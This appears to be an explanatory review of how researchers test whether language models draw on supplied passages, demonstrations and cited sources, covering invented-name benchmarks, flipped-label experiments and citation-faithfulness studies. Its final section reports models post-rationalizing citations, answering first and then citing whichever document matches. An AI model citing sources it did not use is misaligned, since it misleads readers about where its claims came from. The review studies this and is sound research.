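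Models also sometimes report a conflict when there is none, as Luo and colleagues found when they supplied correct documents, so a test of this kind needs a control. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026), which tests AI agents, pairs each conflict with a version that has the same question and the same number of passages but no conflict. If a model objects only in the version with the conflict, the false passage very likely prompted the objection, even if the final answer is the same in both. If the two replies don't differ, the model may have skipped the passage, or it may have read it and silently answered from memory.

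## Can invented names and new facts avoid the conflict?

A swap test contradicts what a model remembers, so a model that keeps its own answer may have read the passage and disbelieved it. Researchers can avoid this conflict by using invented names. If a passage reads "The capital of Velmora is Tarsk", the model has no remembered answer to prefer, because Velmora doesn't exist. An answer of "Tarsk" almost certainly came from the passage. But the test then covers only questions the model could not have answered from memory, and the model may treat those differently from questions it could.

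### Replacing names with markers

The idea is older than today's language models. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, collected about 93,000 CNN and 220,000 Daily Mail articles, which the publishers had summarized in bullet points. They removed a name from a bullet point and had a program find it in the article. They worried that a program could fill many of these gaps without the article. For example, one Daily Mail headline becomes "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X". A program that has only counted which words tend to follow which in that newspaper would answer "cancer".

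They therefore disguised the names in three steps:

1. Use a program to find the expressions that refer to the same person, place or thing, such as "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson".
2. Replace each group of expressions with a marker, such as "ent212".
3. Shuffle the markers every time the item is loaded.

In the question about which producer will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, Clarkson then becomes ent212, and the answer, Oisin Tymon, becomes ent193. Someone who followed the news might remember Tymon's name but would still need the article to work out which marker stands for him. Without the third step, a program could learn facts about ent212 during training just as it learns facts about Clarkson.

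Hermann and colleagues claimed that a program could now succeed only by using the article, and that its score would therefore measure reading comprehension. Their own baselines support the first claim better than the second, because a program could score well above chance by counting markers in the article and ignoring what the sentences state. Choosing the most frequent marker gave the right answer to 33.2% of the CNN questions and 25.5% of the Daily Mail ones. Ruling out markers that already appeared in the question raised this to 39.3% and 32.8%. With about 26 markers in an article, a random guess would be right about 4% of the time. The best trained programs scored 63.8% on CNN and 69.0% on Daily Mail.

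Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, checked 100 CNN questions by hand. They also built two programs. One ranked the names by simple features, such as how often a name occurred and whether the words next to it matched those next to the gap. The other was a small neural network. On the full CNN test they scored 67.9% and 73.6%, both better than the 2015 programs. Their results on the hand-checked questions were:

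| What the question requires | Questions | Simple program right | Neural network right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the exact words around the gap | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Recognizing a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Using a partial clue | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unanswerable: names wrongly grouped | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard for people | 17 | 2 | 1 |

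Only two questions clearly required more than one sentence, so a high score shows little more than that a program can find and match the right sentence. The last two rows also limit the score to about 75% in practice.

Disguising the names caused some of these failures. In one of the 2015 examples, a car bomb explodes "in X", and the article contains markers for both a city and its province. The program chose the province, but the expected answer was the city. In another, "Kate Middleton" and "The Duchess of Cambridge" had different markers, so the program was marked wrong even though it chose the right woman. A wrong answer in this test is therefore weak evidence that a program failed to read.

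### The same facts under real and invented names

A marker hides even harmless information, such as whether a name belongs to a person or a city. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHWORLDS*, kept this information by using realistic invented names. They made two collections of more than 6,000 articles each, which describe the same facts in nearly identical sentences but use different names:

1. Take a connected set of facts from Wikidata, a public database.
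2. Give each named thing an invented name of the same kind, and keep related names consistent. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Shift all dates by 39 years.
3. Have a language model write articles from the renamed facts. It can't add what it remembers about Austria if Austria has another name.
4. Put the real names back to make the second collection.

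An invented name can still reveal the original. "Torioka" for Tokyo would suggest Japan, and an article about the element einsteinium would reveal which scientist it was named after. Gu and colleagues removed pages with the second kind of leak. They also told a model that each page described something real under a false name, asked it to guess what, and dropped every page whose subject it identified.

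If *P*<sub>R</sub> is a model's score with real names and *P*<sub>S</sub> its score with invented ones, the *knowledge advantage gap* is:

KA = *P*<sub>R</sub> − *P*<sub>S</sub>

They measured this gap on two tasks. The first has 1,200 questions that combine facts from several articles, such as who gave his name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. The answer is George Vancouver, or Altheon Metronis in the invented world. The score is the word overlap with the right answer. The second has 1,000 pairs of pages, and the model has to get from one page to the other by following at most 30 links. The score is the share of pairs on which it succeeds. The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini and the range of gaps across models (four for the questions, six for navigation).

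| Task and setting | Real names | Invented names | Gap | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no articles | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 15.5 to 21.4 |
| Questions, all needed articles supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | −10.3 to −2.0 |
| Questions, one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 20.1 to 25.4 |
| Questions, repeated searches | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 to 16.2 |
| Navigation, links only | 50.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 | 15.4 to 31.0 |
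| Navigation, links and page text | 52.3 | 30.6 | 21.7 | 9.1 to 21.7 |

GPT-5-mini scored almost zero on the invented questions without articles and 90.1 with them, so nearly all of that score must have come from the articles. When they had the articles they needed, all four models did better with invented names than with real ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that real names let memory interfere with reading. The higher scores are also evidence against the worry that invented names are harder to understand, at least when the model has the right text.

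The text was harder to find when the names were invented. With one search per question, the search program placed 45.0% of the needed articles among its top five results, compared with 56.1% when the names were real. The program uses a language model to index the articles, so it too may have benefited from familiar names. Much of the gap of 25.4 arose because GPT-5-mini never received the text, so the gap alone does not show that the model reads unfamiliar text badly.

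A small gap doesn't show that a model ignored its memory. If memory corrected 5 answers in 100 and made 7 wrong, the gap would be −2, although memory had affected 12 answers. The gap-filler, the imaginary model that reads only when its memory fails, could have a gap of zero if it answered all the real questions correctly from memory and all the invented ones correctly from the articles.

The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence. When the models navigated with real names but saw only links, GPT-5-mini mentioned something in 48% of its steps that had not appeared on any page it had visited. When the models could also see the page text, the share fell to 35% for GPT-5-mini, and from 60% to 15% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both models were evidently still drawing on memory even with the page text available, which the scores alone could not have shown.

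### Two passages that differ in one made-up value

A right answer about an invented fact could still be a good guess. To address this, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) used paired passages in *Encode Once, Answer Many*. They were testing ways to store a document in a small set of extra weights, so they needed evidence that the answers came from the document. They took passages from existing question sets and made two copies of each, replacing a fact that answered the question with a different made-up value in each copy. One copy might name the capital as Tarsk and the other as Ondrel, with the same question asked about both.

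The pair is stronger evidence than one passage. Suppose a model ignores the value. The two copies are otherwise identical, so it has the same probability *p* of answering "Tarsk" whichever copy it gets, and the same probability *q* of answering "Ondrel". If the two runs are independent, it gets both right with probability *pq*, which is at most 1/4 because *p* + *q* can't exceed 1. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it gives the same answer to both copies and can't get both right. With a single passage, a model that ignored the value could be right every time if the rest of the text made the answer easy to guess.

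Zhong and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. Without the passage, it gave the right value 0.4% of the time and never got both copies of a pair right. With the passage in the prompt, it gave the right value 93.8% of the time and the other copy's value only 0.2% of the time. It got both copies right in 88.6% of pairs, and therefore exactly one right in 10.4%. A test with only one copy of each passage would have counted about half of the pairs with one right answer as successes.

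These passages came from existing question sets, so the model may have remembered some of the original facts. If it answers "Paris" to both copies, it may have ignored the made-up values or disbelieved them. Zhong and colleagues also wrote passages about fictional people, organizations and places, so that the model had no original facts to remember. It answered 91.4% of the questions about these passages correctly with the passage and 1.3% without it.

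### Fictional documents

A wrong answer is also easier to interpret with a fictional document, because the model has no competing fact in memory. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty made this argument in 2024 in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*. They started with 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory, such as what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for. One version of the text gave the true answer, women's rights. Another gave "immigrants's rights". A third replaced Wollstonecraft with an invented people and said "The Zogloxians fought for women's rights".

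All the models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, did almost perfectly on the invented version. The researchers then made the sentence hypothetical, stating only what the Zogloxians would have fought for if their society had been progressive, and asked again what they fought for. The answer was no longer in the text, but the models often replied "women's rights". Every model did much worse on these hypothetical statements. If the sentence had been about Wollstonecraft, the same reply could have come from memory, but memory can't explain mistakes about the invented Zogloxians, so they must be failures to understand the sentence.

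More recent benchmarks use much longer fictional documents. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts, including the complete legal system of a fictional country, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Some contexts are invented, some are altered versions of real material, and others come from specialized or very recent sources. According to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), GPT-5.1 solved less than 1% of the tasks without the contexts. With the contexts, it solved 23.7%, the best result when the benchmark appeared in February 2026.

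GPT-5.1 must have used the context to solve nearly all the tasks it got right. Its failures on the other 76% are harder to interpret. Dou and colleagues found that models often ignored parts of the context, but also reasoned poorly over long texts and did not follow instructions. A model can read a fictional law correctly and still decide the case wrongly. The altered material can also contradict what a model remembers, so this benchmark doesn't avoid conflict entirely.

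Such documents can take a lot of work to make. Experts spent about 20 hours on average on each CL-bench context and its tasks. Gu and colleagues generated both of their collections and the questions automatically for about $372 in model fees, but their method needs an existing database of consistent facts.

### New facts, and why they expire

Recent news is an easier source of unfamiliar text. Without a passage, the models in *FutureBench* could answer few questions about events after their training cutoffs. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) uses articles published on 17 and 18 November 2025, months after the cutoffs of the models it tests, and bases 200 of its questions on facts specific to those articles. It warns that earlier text may have foreshadowed some of the events. For example, a model's training data could include reports of a planned merger long before an article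 reports its completion.

New text doesn't always contain new facts, either. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) tested models on clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Qwen2.5-14B answered 65.0% of 8,950 clues broadcast after its training cutoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95.0% of a sample of 300 labeled the same way. Many of these clues were about old facts. A researcher who assumed that a model couldn't answer recent questions without a passage would credit the passage with answers the model could already give.

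General knowledge can give away an answer even in fiction. A reader who has never heard of the Zogloxians might guess that they fought for rights or independence. For *FictionalQA* (2025), a language model wrote 7,500 questions about invented documents, then tried to answer each one with and without its document. The researchers removed exact duplicates and the questions the model could answer without the document, which left 3,036. A closed-book test is therefore necessary even when every document is invented, though the total doesn't show how many questions were guessable because duplicates were also removed.

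Facts that are new today will be in the training text of later models. Gu and colleagues give the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 set of questions designed to be unanswerable without the accompanying text. Llama 3.3 70B later had a word-overlap score of more than 26% on it without being given any documents. Invented documents have the same problem once someone publishes them online. Researchers can generate new documents, but then they can't directly compare a new model's score with an older model's score on the previous set.

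### When the model has an answer of its own

A perfect score on invented facts shows that a model can take an answer from a text. A model that uses the text only when its memory has no answer would also get a perfect score, so invented facts can't show whether a model used a passage that agreed with its memory.

The 2024 experiment shows how much a model's behavior can change when it already has an answer in memory. GPT-3.5, which had done almost perfectly with the Zogloxians, scored below 70% on word overlap when the text contradicted its memory, as did GPT-4 with one version of the instructions. In 93% of the errors on plain statements that contradicted memory, the models declined to answer, and in the other 7% they gave the remembered answer. With instructions that stressed copying the exact words of the text, GPT-4 was almost unaffected by such contradictions, but its memory still influenced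 its answers when the text contained a hypothetical statement.

Zhong and colleagues found a smaller difference for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When a passage contradicted a well-known fact, such as the location of a landmark, the model gave the passage's answer 84.7% of the time, compared with 91.4% for fictional facts. It gave the original fact in 11.9% of cases. The two sets used different passages, so the questions themselves may explain some of the difference. But the model could evidently read, and a test with only fictional facts would have missed the cases where it gave the original fact instead of the passage's answer.

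## Do examples in the prompt teach a model, or remind it of what it knows?

The context in a prompt can be worked examples instead of a passage. Suppose a prompt lists a dozen film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and ends with an unlabeled review. A language model will usually continue with a suitable label, even though its weights have not changed. Researchers call this *in-context learning* and the worked examples *demonstrations*.

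The demonstrations may teach the model which label goes with which kind of review, as the name suggests, or they may only remind it what kind of answer to give, since it has already learned what "positive" and "negative" mean. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls these possibilities *task learning* and *task recognition*. Both lead to the same answers if the demonstrations carry the usual labels, so high accuracy doesn't show which one occurred. Similarly, a right answer doesn't show that a model used a passage that agrees with what it had already learned.

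### Changing the labels

Researchers therefore keep the reviews and change the labels. Suppose a model labels 90% of reviews correctly without demonstrations, and half of the test reviews are positive. We would expect roughly these accuracies:

| Labels in the demonstrations | Model that ignores the labels | Model that learns only from the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 90% | 90% |
| Random | 90% | 50% |
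| Flipped | 90% | 10% |
| "foo" and "bar" | 50% | 90% |

With random labels, nothing about a review predicts its label, so a model that learns only from the labels has to guess. With flipped labels, every positive review is labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive". A model that learns this rule mislabels the reviews it would otherwise have labeled correctly, so its accuracy falls to 10%. With "foo" for positive reviews and "bar" for negative ones, the words' meanings don't help, so a model that ignores which reviews go with which word can only guess.

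The scores for random and flipped labels in the table compare the model's answers with the true labels. Some researchers flip the labels of the test reviews too, so a model that follows the flipped rule scores 90% instead of 10%. With either scoring method, a model that scores 50% with flipped labels may have followed the rule on half of the reviews, guessed, or given the same label every time.

### Random labels cost little

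In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave the examples in the prompt random labels, using 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They tested six language models, with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, and counted them as 12 because they used each in two ways. The direct method chooses the label that is most probable given the input, while the channel method chooses the label that makes the input most probable.

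With 16 demonstrations, replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all models. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Demonstrations with random labels were usually still much better than none, so most of the benefit of demonstrations could not have come from correct labels.

Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. In three of four comparisons, the models kept at least 92% of the improvement they got from correct demonstrations. In the fourth, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification. The multiple-choice results are weak evidence about whether models can learn a reversed rule, because wrong options to unrelated questions don't form such a rule.

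The demonstrations affected the models in other ways. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with unrelated sentences, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of four setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered the direct method's scores by 5 to 16 points. The models therefore used the demonstrations to identify the kind of text and the available labels, even where the pairing of text and label made little difference. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) soon argued that the pairing did matter in some settings.

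### Larger models follow flipped labels

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) describes a test with flipped labels on six two-label tasks, with 16 demonstrations for each label. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. If the model followed the flipped rule on a share *f* of the items and the usual meanings on the rest, its accuracy would be:

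0.903 − 0.806*f*

Setting this equal to 0.225 gives an *f* of about 0.84. Small models changed much less and often stayed above 50%. The largest GPT-3 model fell to about 50% but not clearly below it.

OpenAI had not published the sizes of some of these models. The comparison is cleaner for Google's PaLM, because its three versions were trained on the same text and differed only in size. With all labels flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but no version of Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained further to follow instructions, fell below chance.

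This further training made the smallest model better at learning a new rule from demonstrations. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the smallest PaLM. But the training also made the model less likely to follow a rule that contradicted the meanings of the labels. As with false passages, a model may not follow flipped labels even though it can learn from labels.

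Replacing the usual labels with arbitrary ones, "foo" and "bar", also hurt small models more than large ones. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion weights scored close to chance, while the version with 540 billion scored well above it. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* similarly found that task learning improved with model size and more demonstrations, but task recognition did not.

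### Why the two results are compatible

The table of expected accuracies leaves out a model that weighs the labels in the prompt against what it learned in training. Suppose such a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that "positive" and "negative" have their usual meanings rather than the reverse. Each correctly labeled demonstration multiplies these odds by 3, and each wrongly labeled one divides them by 3.

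If 8 of the 16 random labels are right, the right and wrong labels cancel out, and the odds in favor of the usual meanings stay at 1,000 to 1. If 10 are wrong, the odds fall to about 12 to 1, and the model still uses the usual meanings. It switches to the reversed meanings only if at least 12 are wrong, which happens in about 4% of random sets, so its average accuracy would fall only from 90% to about 87%.

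Sixteen flipped labels, however, all support the reversed meanings. They divide the odds against those meanings by 3<sup>16</sup>, or about 43 million, which leaves odds of about 43,000 to 1 in their favor. Accuracy then falls to 10%.

These odds are invented, but they show how a model can lose only 3 points with random labels even though every label affects it. A small loss with random labels shows that the model doesn't need correct labels to do the task, but the same model can still lose many points with flipped labels, which shows that consistent evidence can outweigh its memory.

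*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes real models with a formula of this kind, in which evidence from the demonstrations adds to an initial preference. One test systematically switched three sentiment labels for financial news. The model eventually followed the switched labels, but it needed many more demonstrations than it did to adopt a personality trait in the paper's other tests.

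### Labels matter even when accuracy hardly changes

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label test and also measured the probability that a model gave to the right label. They used nine tasks and varied the number of demonstrations from zero to as many as fitted in the prompt. If a model did better than guessing when the demonstrations had correct labels, random labels almost always lowered this probability.

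For Llama 2 70B on film reviews, the average log probability fell by 0.51, which corresponds to a probability about 40% lower. A drop from 0.95 to 0.57, for example, wouldn't change the model's answer on a two-label task, so a researcher who counted only right answers would miss it.

Kossen and colleagues suggest four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from random labels. Min and colleagues did not measure probabilities. They used 16 demonstrations, while the effect grows with more. Only one of their models had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more strongly to random labels. Some of their scores may also have been close to chance, so random labels could not have lowered them much.

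Kossen and colleagues tested whether models could learn something new by asking them to identify the writer of private messages between two of the researchers. The messages could not have been in any training text, so the models could not have learned the two writing styles in training. They still did significantly better than guessing, so they must have learned the styles from the labeled messages in the prompt.

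But the labels did not fully override what the models had learned in training. When the demonstrations contradicted the labels' usual meanings, performance leveled off before the models followed the new rule consistently. Additional instructions helped but did not solve the problem. The models also gave more weight to demonstrations near the end of the prompt, so the order of the labels can affect the result.

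### Training a model to use the labels

If a prompt contains both clear instructions and familiar labels, a model can do the task without using the demonstrations. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) removed both. They trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets without instructions, replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, words and strings of letters. The model could then find the right label only by working out the rule from the demonstrations.

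Wei and colleagues tested the models on other tasks, flipping the labels in both the demonstrations and the test. A higher score therefore means that the model followed the demonstrations more often. Scores rose by 26.5 points for the version with 8 billion weights, 33.7 for the one with 62 billion and 34.0 for the one with 540 billion. The training had never included flipped labels, so the rise suggests that the models had learned to rely more on demonstrations in general. But their average scores were still not significantly better than guessing.

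The smallest model also got worse at ordinary prompts with instructions and the usual labels. Its accuracy fell from 63.9% to 57.6%, while the larger models improved slightly. Wei and colleagues suspect that the training overrode some of the smallest model's existing knowledge.

### An override rate that can only be zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested whether more recent small models can follow flipped labels, using eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights, eight tasks and up to eight demonstrations. It reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every case and concludes that demonstrations can't override the meanings of labels in models of this size.

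The rate is the share of test items on which the model's answer matches both the true label and the flipped one. For a positive review, the true label is "POS" and the flipped label is "NEG", so no answer can match both. In the tasks with three or four labels, each label changes to the next in a cycle, so the true and flipped labels also always differ. The rate is therefore zero by definition, even for a model that follows the flipped labels perfectly.

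The accuracies in the same paper are more informative. On one set of film reviews, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was right 91.9% of the time with eight correct demonstrations and 37.4% with eight flipped ones, which means it gave the flipped label to 62.6% of the reviews in the second case. Gemma 3 4B followed the flipped demonstrations much less and was still right 81.6% of the time. None of the models switched completely, but some followed the flipped labels more than half the time. They might have done so more often with more demonstrations, since the 2023 tests that showed flipping used 32.

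When there are more than two labels, a fall in accuracy doesn't show how often a model followed the demonstrations. On a task with four news topics, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave the true label to 43.9% of the articles and the flipped label, the one that fitted the demonstrations, to 20.8%. The other 35.3% got neither. A better measure would count how many of the items that a model labels correctly without demonstrations get the flipped label when demonstrations are added.

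Krishna Kumar also argues that correct demonstrations mainly refine what a model would do anyway. On 86.4% of the film reviews, the instruction-tuned Llama was right both with and without demonstrations. But it was right on 90.4% of the reviews without demonstrations and 92.5% with them, so it had to be right both times on at least about 83%, however it produced its answers.

### Measuring both influences at once

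Counting answers shows which influence was stronger, but both may have contributed. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, separate the two by comparing probabilities. They gave models 12 demonstrations of a simple distinction, such as sentences about animals versus food, once with the usual labels ("animal" and "food") and once with the labels swapped.

Their *margin* is the logarithm of the probability of the label that fits the demonstrations, minus the same figure for the other label. The meanings of the words raise this margin when the labels are usual and lower it when they are flipped. Half the sum of the two margins therefore estimates the influence of the demonstrations, and half the difference estimates the influence of word meaning. The results for four sizes of the Qwen3 base model were:

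| Weights | Margin, usual labels | Margin, flipped labels | Influence of demonstrations | Influence of word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

With flipped labels, the smallest model had almost no preference for either word because the demonstrations influenced it about as much as word meaning did, and the two canceled out. Someone who looked only at its answers might wrongly conclude that it couldn't learn from the labels. Both influences grew with model size, but the influence of the demonstrations grew faster, which helps to explain why the ability to follow flipped labels seemed to appear only in large models. The calculation assumes that the two influences add up in the same way in both prompts.

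Other types of model learn from labels too. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) compared small transformers, the usual design for language models, with Mamba models, which process text by updating a running summary, and with mixtures of the two. The share of correct labels affected all of them. Wang and colleagues note that this contradicts Min and colleagues. Demonstrations also improved every model's results on flipped tasks, including those of two models that had gained almost nothing from correctly labelled ones.

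That improvement is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because Wang and colleagues scored the answers against the flipped labels. On a two-label task, a model that is right 70% of the time by the original labels without demonstrations scores only 30% by the flipped ones. If flipped demonstrations only made its answers random, its score would rise to 50%.

### Labels that are all the same, or that disagree

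Labels can also change a model's answers without teaching it which input goes with which label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small models eight descriptions of animals, all labeled "cat", and then a description of a dog. The models preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstration labels were balanced. The models may still have learned a rule from the demonstrations, since "always answer cat" fits all eight.

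Liu then used five nonsense words as labels. The models gave these words 42% to 67% of the total probability, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the demonstrations as a complete list of possible answers. The high probability of the nonsense words supports this better than the low probability of "dog". In a related test with four animals, the right label had a probability of at most 0.2% even without demonstrations, so the nonsense labels could not have lowered it much.

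Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, chose two tasks that models can't do from memory and could only guess at without demonstrations. In one, the model has to work out from solved examples which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for, such as addition or multiplication. In the other, the demonstrations give translations of made-up words.

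A single demonstration that followed a different rule lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58. Accuracy fell even when the other seven demonstrations were correct. In the arithmetic task, when the false demonstration turned a right answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B had applied the false rule 81% of the time.

When Min and colleagues gave the demonstrations random labels, many of the demonstrations became wrong, but scores fell by only a few points. Those models could use the labels' usual meanings, while the models in this experiment had nothing in memory to correct the false example.

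## Does a correct citation show that the source was used?

A correct citation shows that a document supports a statement, but not that the model got the statement from the document. A model can answer from memory and then cite whichever document agrees with it. The usual ways of scoring citations give such a model full marks.

### How citation scores work

Many citation scores follow a scheme called Attributable to Identified Sources, which Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) describe in *CiteEval*. For each sentence in an answer, a grader, who may be a person or a program, joins the cited passages together and rates the sentence 1 if it follows from them and 0 if it doesn't. The grader considers only the sentence and the cited text. Two models that write the same sentence and cite the same passage therefore get the same rating, even if one copied the fact from the passage and the other produced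 it from training.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a similar score for commercial research tools, based on whether the web page behind each citation supports the claim. Accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. These figures don't measure how often the claim came from the cited page.

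A system can even score well on citation when the documents it cites can't be the source of its statements. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares programs that cite while they write with programs that add citations to a finished draft. On one collection of general questions, the best method of citing afterwards found 75% of the sources listed as correct, compared with 37% for the best method of citing while writing. On FEVER, a collection of claims to verify, the programs that cited afterwards were given claims that were already written, so no document could have helped them produce the wording. They still scored 75% for correctness, although the programs that cited while writing scored 94%.

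For most high-stakes uses, Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written, because this covers more of the relevant sources. That makes sense if readers want to check the claims, but it doesn't help them find out where the claims came from.

### The Berlin example

Besides the document naming Berlin as the capital of Germany, the example by Wallat and colleagues includes one stating only that Berlin has the best nightlife. They distinguish three cases:

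- The model takes the answer from the document about the capital and cites that document.
- The model remembers the answer and cites the document about the capital because it agrees.
- The model remembers the answer and cites the document about nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

A support check catches only the citation to the nightlife document.

Their definition of a faithful citation also requires the document to have had a causal effect on the statement. They can't observe that effect directly, so they look for behavior that a faithful citation should rule out. For example, the citation shouldn't change if somebody adds irrelevant text to the context and the answer stays the same.

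### Planting words in another document

To test whether a model used the sources it cited, researchers studied Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. The model's citations apply to short pieces of the answer, usually two to four tokens (words or parts of words), such as "Emperor penguin". The researchers added one of these pieces to the end of a different document, asked the question again, and checked whether the model now cited the altered document for the same words.

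The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized, meaning that the model answered first and found a supporting document afterwards. Other papers have repeated the figure, including *CUE-R* (2026), which reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness.

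The 57% is the rate at which Command R+ cited the altered documents, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. The model can also cite several documents for the same words, so it may have cited the altered document in addition to the original one. The original citation could still be faithful.

The result also does not show that the answers came from memory. A model could read the answer in one document but cite the altered one because it chooses citations by looking for matching words. The experiment gives good evidence that Command R+ partly chooses citations this way, which makes them an unreliable guide to where an answer came from. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and assumed the added text would not change how the model produced its answer.

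Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and made two improvements. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original citation. They also measured how often the model cited the passage for that sentence without the planted words, which was almost never. The table compares the results on Natural Questions.

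| Where the words were planted | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 12% | 10.8% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 57% | 14.0% |
| Cited for something else | 55% | 13.0% |

The rates for random documents are similar, but the other rates are about four times as high for Command R+. Differences between the models or in the number of citations allowed could explain this. Wallat and colleagues also seem to have counted only cases where the original words reappeared in the new answer, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all cases. The last Qwen figure is based on only 69 cases.

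With uncited passages, Khan and Bhuyan found rates of 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on a set about other web pages. They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None was clearly better than the original model, and one was significantly worse on the web pages.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

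Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but their test shows only that they could move about that many citations by planting words. Before they planted the words, the model had cited the passage about Ledger and may well have used it. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model told to answer from the passages might cite it because it is following that instruction. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies.

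Both models date from 2024, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a supporting document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to add a citation after its answer.

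Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing, in this case Uganda. Changing the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. The activations at the answer mattered less than we would expect if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it.

van Dort and Heuss also strengthened the parts of the model that promote citing. This restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were right. Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate processes, at least in this small model. That doesn't show that the answers came from memory, since a model could copy "Kampala" from the document and still decide whether to cite it by matching "Uganda".

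### Settling the question by definition

Some evaluations do label statements by source, but define the sources so that the labels can't identify post-rationalization. In *CiteEval*, annotators assign each sentence of an answer to the user's question, the retrieved passages, earlier sentences of the answer, or the model's own knowledge. Under the guidelines, knowledge counts as the model's own only if it can't be found in, or reasonably inferred from, the other three. If a passage gives Berlin as the capital of Germany, the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" is assigned to the passages, even if the model ignored them.

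The annotators assigned 87.0% of sentences to the passages and only 3.1% to the model's own knowledge. They agreed with one another almost perfectly (0.980, where 1 is complete agreement), which is easier when comparing texts than when inferring how a model produced them. The rule suits its purpose of deciding which sentences need a citation. But the 3.1% is the share of sentences that the supplied text did not account for, including transitional phrases with no factual content, so it is not an estimate of how often the models answered from memory.

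### A benchmark for grounded answers

FACTS Grounding, a widely used benchmark from Google, has a similar limitation. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 prompts, each with a document, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. Other language models judge each response and accept it if it properly addresses the request and the prompt supports every claim that needs support.

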